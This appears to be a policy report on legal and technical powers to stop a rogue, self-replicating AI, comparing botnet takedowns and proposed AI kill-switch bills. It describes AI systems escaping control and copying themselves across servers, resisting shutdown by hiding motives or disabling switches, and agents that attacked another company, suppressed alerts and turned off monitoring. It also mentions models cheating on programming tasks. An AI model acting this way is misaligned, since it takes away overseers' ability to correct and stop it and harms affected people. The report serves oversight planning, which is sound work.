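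Other warrants could fill part of this gap inside the United States. An ordinary warrant covers property in the judge's own district, so if the AI were in only two or three data centers, prosecutors could get a warrant for each. Rule 41(b)(6)(A) allows remote searches when someone has used technology to conceal a computer's location, even if no one has damaged the computer. But these warrants authorize a search or seizure of particular property, so they don't prevent the AI from renting another server the next day.

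Intent is a more basic problem. The computer-crime statute punishes "whoever" intentionally damages a computer or intentionally breaks into one and causes damage. If nobody told the AI to break in, it isn't clear who has committed the crime. Perez notes that a June 2026 executive order directs prosecutors to pursue "anyone who utilizes AI" to hack computers, which also implies a human user.

This might not matter at first. A warrant requires only probable cause, and investigators who find hacked computers normally assume a person is responsible. A warrant application would become harder to justify as evidence accumulated that no person was responsible. Prosecutors might then turn to the developer or deployer, especially one that had kept the system running after learning what it was doing. A firm that had been deceived would be a poor suspect.

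Civil suits have a similar gap. The statutes that prosecutors used against Coreflood require fraud or illegal interception, and a John Doe defendant still stands for an unknown person. An AI that tricked victims into paying it might appear to commit fraud, but fraud requires intent. A court can order a known deployer to stop the system, but the order achieves little if the deployer has lost control of it. A judge could also order hosting companies to help, as in Google's suit, but only in support of a valid case against someone.

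The remote-search rule fits hijacked computers, whose many owners could not respond quickly, but it fits rented servers badly. Companies can cover much of what the warrants miss, because the owner of a rented server can end the contract. The remaining gap is rented servers whose owners won't cooperate, particularly servers outside the United States.

Shutting down servers abroad would require another government's consent or a willing company. Courts disagree about how far their orders reach. Perez notes that Canada's Supreme Court upheld a worldwide order to remove search results, while the EU's highest court declined to require worldwide removal. Gruetzemacher expects that containing a system that has entrenched itself around the world would take either international coordination or violations of other countries' sovereignty. The police in Operation Endgame already know one another's legal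 requirements, so they could probably prepare a joint request faster than police who haven't worked together, though this would help only in countries that cooperate with them.

### An illustration: 100 copies

If 100 copies of an AI are running outside anyone's control when defenders learn of them, and the number doubles every five days, there will be 100 × 2^(*t*/5) copies after *t* days. That is about 115 after one day, roughly the time a judge needs, and about 19,400 after 38 days, the time it took to get the Exchange warrant.

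These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody knows how fast a rogue AI would spread. It also could not keep doubling forever. If each copy needed eight specialized chips, 19,400 copies would need about 155,000 chips, and someone would probably notice that many in use. The table therefore assumes that the AI can find enough hardware for only 5,000 copies. The 14-day column matches the final stage of the VPNFilter case, when a nearly complete investigation became urgent.

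| Doubling time | After 1 day | After 14 days | After 38 days | Reaches 5,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 200 | 5,000 | 5,000 | After 6 days |
| 5 days | 115 | 696 | 5,000 | After 28 days |
| 20 days | 104 | 162 | 373 | After 113 days |

With a doubling time of five days or more, the day a judge takes to approve a warrant makes little difference, because almost all the growth happens during preparation. With a doubling time of one day, even a same-day warrant is slow. Stopping the AI could also take more than one warrant. In the Joanap case, the FBI needed a new warrant before it could try each new source of addresses. An AI that changed its methods every day could stay ahead of a court that took a day to approve each response. Broader orders would help, like the German one that covered Emotet servers the police had not yet discovered.

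The hardware limit affects the number of copies defenders face more than the speed of approval does. At the fastest growth rate, the AI reaches the limit of 5,000 copies within a week, so defenders face 5,000 copies whether they need 14 days or 38. But those copies may do harm the whole time.

In this example, if defenders remove 99% of the copies, the remaining 1% needs about 6.6 doublings to return to the old number, which takes 33 days at the middle rate and less than a week at the fastest. This is a reason to spend time on mapping before a takedown, even while the AI spreads, just as police waited until they could seize all of Emotet's main servers at once.

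The number of copies is also only a rough measure of difficulty. Three cloud companies could switch off 5,000 copies in their own data centers more easily than police could find 100 copies on hijacked machines in 30 countries. Colgan and colleagues argue that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

### If the copies are everywhere

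In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, another RAND study, Vermeer (2025) assumes that other responses have failed. An AI has spread, or is about to spread, around the world and threatens catastrophe, and the United States must act alone at short notice. For the scenario of an AI that copies itself across the internet and coordinates the copies, Vermeer cites a 2024 METR analysis of "rogue replication". Vermeer considers three last-resort measures.

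The first is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Ordinary buildings would shield many of the computers inside, but the power grid that people depend on might fail. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

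Shutting down the internet would be less violent but probably incomplete. Twelve organizations operate the root servers at the top of the domain name system, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. If the government could make all twelve stop, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, once stored copies of the answers expired. But an AI could use numerical addresses instead of domain names, as Emotet did. Physically disconnecting the network would mean disabling more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, and traffic could still take other routes.

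The remaining option is to release other AI programs to fight the rogue one, either by using up the computing power it needs or by hunting down its copies. Vermeer considers this more promising, but highly speculative.

None of the three options is reliable, so Vermeer concludes that prevention matters most and that governments should coordinate before a crisis. The Conficker response supports this recommendation for early coordination, since ICANN had trouble finding the right people in some countries even with four weeks' notice. Vermeer's study deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centers, so it does not show that a smaller outbreak would be unstoppable.

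### Could defenders' AI shorten the preparation?

AI already speeds up some of the work, as Microsoft found when analyzing malware code and Hugging Face found when analyzing its attack log. Officials could presumably also use AI to draft affidavits and to test a removal tool on many kinds of machine at once. Some participants in every session of the RAND exercise argued that the country would need AI to defend against AI-enabled attacks.

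Vermeer identifies a possible advantage for the defenders. A defensive system could legally use whole data centers, while a rogue AI would have to gather computing power from machines it had broken into. The extra computing power could matter a great deal in a contest to analyze code or find copies. But the defensive system might be too slow to catch the rogue AI if people supervised it closely, and might cause a second emergency if they gave it enough freedom to succeed.

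The slowest part of the botnet cases was often getting access to servers rather than analysis. The FBI depended on the French police for access to PlugX's server, and the Dutch police had to wait until Emotet's operators moved their servers out of Russia. More computing power would not have secured Russia's cooperation. AI would therefore shorten preparation most when the rogue system was on machines in cooperative countries and defenders mainly needed to understand it. It would help less when they knew where the system was but could not get to it.

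Companies are also trying to remove the human decision from shutting down their own machines. OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). For accidents that develop faster than people can respond, Gruetzemacher recommends similar automatic "circuit breakers", like the rules that halt a stock market during a crash, and thinks companies and governments could install them now without much political difficulty. Against a hostile AI, Gruetzemacher prefers planned escalation, which would need national-security authorization.

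Automatic shutdown would have saved OpenAI most of the five and a half hours between its alert and its response on 19 July. But it would produce false alarms, and Italy's 30-minute rule shows how much damage a block can do when nobody checks it first. A company can accept that risk more easily for its own test runs than for a service that hospitals use. The shutdown mechanism would also have to be one the AI can't tamper with, since OpenAI's agents have already suppressed alerts and switched off monitoring.

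## Proposed emergency powers over AI systems

A company can automate the shutdown of its own models without a new law, but a US agency that wants to force a shutdown has to rely on a law written for another purpose, as the Commerce Department did when it used export controls against Anthropic. Since July 2026, members of Congress and the governor of California have proposed explicit powers to issue emergency shutdown orders, which are government or court orders to stop an AI system or cut off what it runs on. The press often calls this a kill switch. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

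### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed proposal is the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it in late July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

The bill would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. The secretary would act through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA, and would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto an order. The secretary would first have to determine that one of these events had occurred outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

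- the system interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage;
- it hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions.

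The order would have to be proportionate, and could range from suspending one account to shutting down the whole system. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, notify users and confirm that it had complied "as soon as practicable". It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer. If the secretary didn't answer, the request would be treated as refused. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

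The triggers are broad, but they cover only events that have already happened. Models often, in small ways, pursue goals their developers didn't intend, such as by cheating on a programming task, so an official could find a qualifying event on almost any day. An official who learned that an AI was about to attack a power grid would have to cite some earlier misconduct, which the broad wording would probably make easy.

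The exception for testing is a more serious flaw. OpenAI could have argued that its agents' whole attack on Hugging Face was structured testing. The government could have replied that a test stops being structured once the agents break into another company. The bill doesn't settle this, but Congress could easily limit the exception to events that stay inside the test environment.

The bill also leaves gaps in who must obey. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, these definitions could exclude a model released this year or one that a developer uses only internally. The hypothetical mid-sized firm in the Brown University paper would probably be too small. The secretary would have to update the definitions within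 90 days of the bill's passage and could close some of these gaps then.

Rep. Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill in 2026, according to his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The bill was referred to a committee when he introduced it and remains a proposal.

### The other American proposals

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, probably Senate bill 5417. It would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the developer decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul wanted a bipartisan committee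 to study the risks first, which Kennedy thought would only cause more delay. The objection did not defeat the bill.

Representative Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill with the same name and a similar requirement on 24 September, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Another House bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act of 15 September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for controlling AI agents (McEachran, 2026, *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*).

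California began with an executive order on 18 September, in which Governor Gavin Newsom told the state's Government Operations Agency to speed up new AI oversight laws. The order also told the agency to develop recommendations with outside experts (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). One idea was to require a kill switch, which was part of a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The order itself did not give anyone the power to shut down a model.

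The recommendations followed on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that companies develop verified procedures to shut down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would use this power if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Companies would also have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The legislature returns on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with legislators on "real shutdown authority".

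On 19 November three members of Congress released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would let the federal government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* (2026).

Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which Politico published in October, would give courts the largest role. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part.

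The table compares the proposals, all of which apply mainly to AI developers.

| Proposal | Who could order a shutdown | On what evidence | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A listed event has occurred | By the same department within a week; an appeals court if the company petitions |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Nobody outside the company | The company's own judgment | None |
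| California's recommendations | State officials | An emergency, so far undefined | Unclear |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Federal government | Serious and immediate danger | Unclear |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | Before the order |

### Britain's refusal

The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, quotes the argument that even with one, Britain would remain exposed to superintelligent systems created in the United States.

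A British order could cut off customers in Britain or shut down a data center there, but it could not stop a model running on American servers, which is a good reason not to rely on a British shutdown power alone. The power would still be useful, because copies of a rogue AI might run in Britain, and other countries would then need British help to stop them. The Emotet takedown worked because each country could act on its own territory.

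### Who controls each switch

The bills mostly assume that the developer can stop the system. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), shows why this assumption is often wrong. It describes several levels at which someone could intervene, from chips and buildings to software and networks. Each level has an "intervention owner" with the technical control to carry out an order, and that owner may not be the developer.

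Interventions at any level can be narrow or broad. A network company can block one address or disconnect many, and a data center operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, restricting that person's access may be enough, but stopping an agent that has escaped without its deployer noticing may require broader action by several owners at once.

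Before issuing an order, officials would have to find out where the incident is coming from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who can carry it out and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. Botnet investigators spent much of their preparation on the same questions.

The AI Kill Switch Act resolves these questions only when the developer still controls the machines. The bill might cover a cloud company that sold a covered model, but it would not cover domain registries, internet providers, or companies that only rent out servers. If a rogue AI had copied itself to rented servers, the secretary could order its developer to shut it down, but the developer would be unable to.

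Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models may also resist a shutdown by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and that researchers have already caught them trying all three. DW objects that the power would still depend on profit-driven companies to cooperate. That objection is weaker for companies the bill covers. A company that earned $500 million a year from its model would make about $1.4 million a day, far less than the maximum fine of $20 million. The fine would matter less to the largest developers.

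### Which stage each proposal would shorten

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an order without waiting for a judge. That wait was usually a day or less in the botnet cases, so the Act would save little approval time while removing independent review before the order. The Act would be more useful in providing a clear legal basis for acting against a developer's model, because prosecutors would no longer have to find a human criminal or show that someone had damaged a computer first.

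The duty to maintain a working shutdown mechanism would probably save more time. OpenAI needed ten days to find and stop every version of the model behind the Hugging Face attack. A company that kept an up-to-date list of where each version was running could do this much faster. Kennedy's and Kean's bills could achieve this too, even though they give officials no power to issue orders. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, quotes a supporter who says no current law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems.

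Faster reporting could shorten the time before anyone asks for permission. California's 48-hour deadline is much better suited to an emergency than the 15 days in the AI Kill Switch Act. But neither deadline helps until the company recognizes that something serious has happened, which OpenAI's staff failed to do for weeks.

Anthropic's draft would still require a court's approval, which could be quick if the judge heard only from the government at first. The strict legal standard would cause more delay than the judge's review, because showing that an unprecedented catastrophe is imminent would be harder than meeting the legal tests in the botnet cases, and the government could spend days or weeks gathering the evidence.

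None of these proposals would do much to shorten the search for copies of a rogue AI on other people's machines. This kind of search took botnet investigators the longest.

### Saving time without removing review

Congress could provide for both a fast order and an independent check. US law already lets investigators start some kinds of surveillance in an emergency and get a judge's approval afterwards.

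Under 18 U.S.C. 2518(7), a specially designated officer can begin a wiretap without a court order if, for example, somebody is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. There must be grounds on which a judge could have approved the wiretap, and the officer must apply for approval within 48 hours. If the judge refuses, the wiretap must end, and the law treats the recordings as illegally obtained.

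The rule for pen registers, which record the numbers or addresses a line contacts but not the content, sets a stricter deadline (18 U.S.C. 3125). Investigators must stop unless a judge approves the surveillance within 48 hours, and applying within that time is not enough. Qualifying emergencies include an ongoing attack on a protected computer, so the rule already covers some of what a rogue AI might do.

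An AI law could copy the pen-register rule by letting an official order a shutdown immediately, with the order lapsing after 48 hours unless a judge confirmed it. This would be as fast as Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, but the government would have to justify its order, whereas the bill leaves it to the company to challenge one. Two days should usually be enough for the judge to hear from the developer, which is easy to find, unlike an anonymous botnet operator, and reach a decision. Germany's draft law has a similar three-day limit, while Japan's law requires only notice afterwards.

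The comparison with surveillance is imperfect because a court can exclude an illegal recording from a trial but can't undo the harm to a hospital that lost its software for two days. A law could reduce that harm by requiring officials to start with the mildest measure likely to work, and by compensating customers if the judge finds the order had no basis. Preserving the weights, as Lieu's bill requires, at least lets the company restart the model.

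Lawyers could also draft orders in advance. The FBI reused much of its KV Botnet affidavit in later applications, and a standard application for a rogue AI could contain the legal arguments and leave the facts to be filled in. This would shorten preparation, but a judge could not approve the application in advance, because the Constitution requires a warrant to describe the place agents will search and what they will seize.

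Having judges on call would save less time, since American judges can already approve warrants by telephone. It would still help at weekends. OpenAI's alert on 19 July came on a Sunday, and the FBI's Emotet warrant lapsed over a weekend. A judge on call could also receive technical training beforehand, which might matter more than being available at night.

Rehearsals could save more time than the other measures. Bureau of AI recommends that companies document how to disable each important system, who can do it, how long it takes and what else would stop working. They should then practice, first on paper and later, where possible, on the live system. A drill could have shown OpenAI that it didn't know where all its models were running. Governments could use drills to test whether they can reach cloud companies and network operators at night. McEachran warns that a shutdown could disrupt work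 around the world, so customers need practice too.

### Objections to the powers

An official could shut down the wrong system, or do too much harm by shutting down the right one. The No-IP seizure and Italy's Piracy Shield both cut off many innocent users. Senator Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions. Lieu's bill would exempt most small medical tools, but a tool that relies on a large model would stop working when the model did. The bill would require the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and it suggests moving users to a backup or an earlier version of the model. It would be safer to require such a backup for hospitals and utilities before any emergency.

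A government could also use the power to punish a company it dislikes or favor a competitor. The order against Fable 5, which no judge reviewed beforehand, adds to this concern. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a report to Congress after each order but sets no deadline. Anthropic's draft offers the best protection against abuse, though Anthropic might itself receive such orders and has an interest in making them hard to get. Requiring a judge to confirm each order within 48 hours would deter many abuses without letting a company delay a justified order. An order could still do damage in those two days, especially if an official reissued it each time it lapsed, so a law should require new evidence for a second order.

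*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that it remains dangerously unclear who would decide, what they would shut off and when this would be justified. Lieu's bill specifies who decides, but its triggers are so broad that they hardly limit the decision. Phrases like "serious and immediate danger" leave even more to judgment. More precise triggers could miss some dangers, because nobody can list every way an AI might cause a disaster. A law could allow immediate action after specific events, such as a model copying its weights to an outside server, and require a judge's approval before action in a general category of other cases.

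Attackers could also exploit the power by forging an order to make a company switch off a service that its customers depend on. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customer data to hackers who forged emergency requests from the police. Companies could call a known number to confirm an order, or accept only orders with a cryptographic signature. Either check should take minutes if both sides have set it up beforehand.

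It would be harder to stop an attacker from provoking a real order. An attacker could hijack a model and make it misbehave until officials shut it down for everyone. The AI Kill Switch Act might well allow such an order, because a hijacked model could count as pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Officials could often prevent this by suspending the attacker's account first, which the bill also permits. But they would need to know that a person was behind the behavior, and participants in RAND's exercise found that hard to determine.
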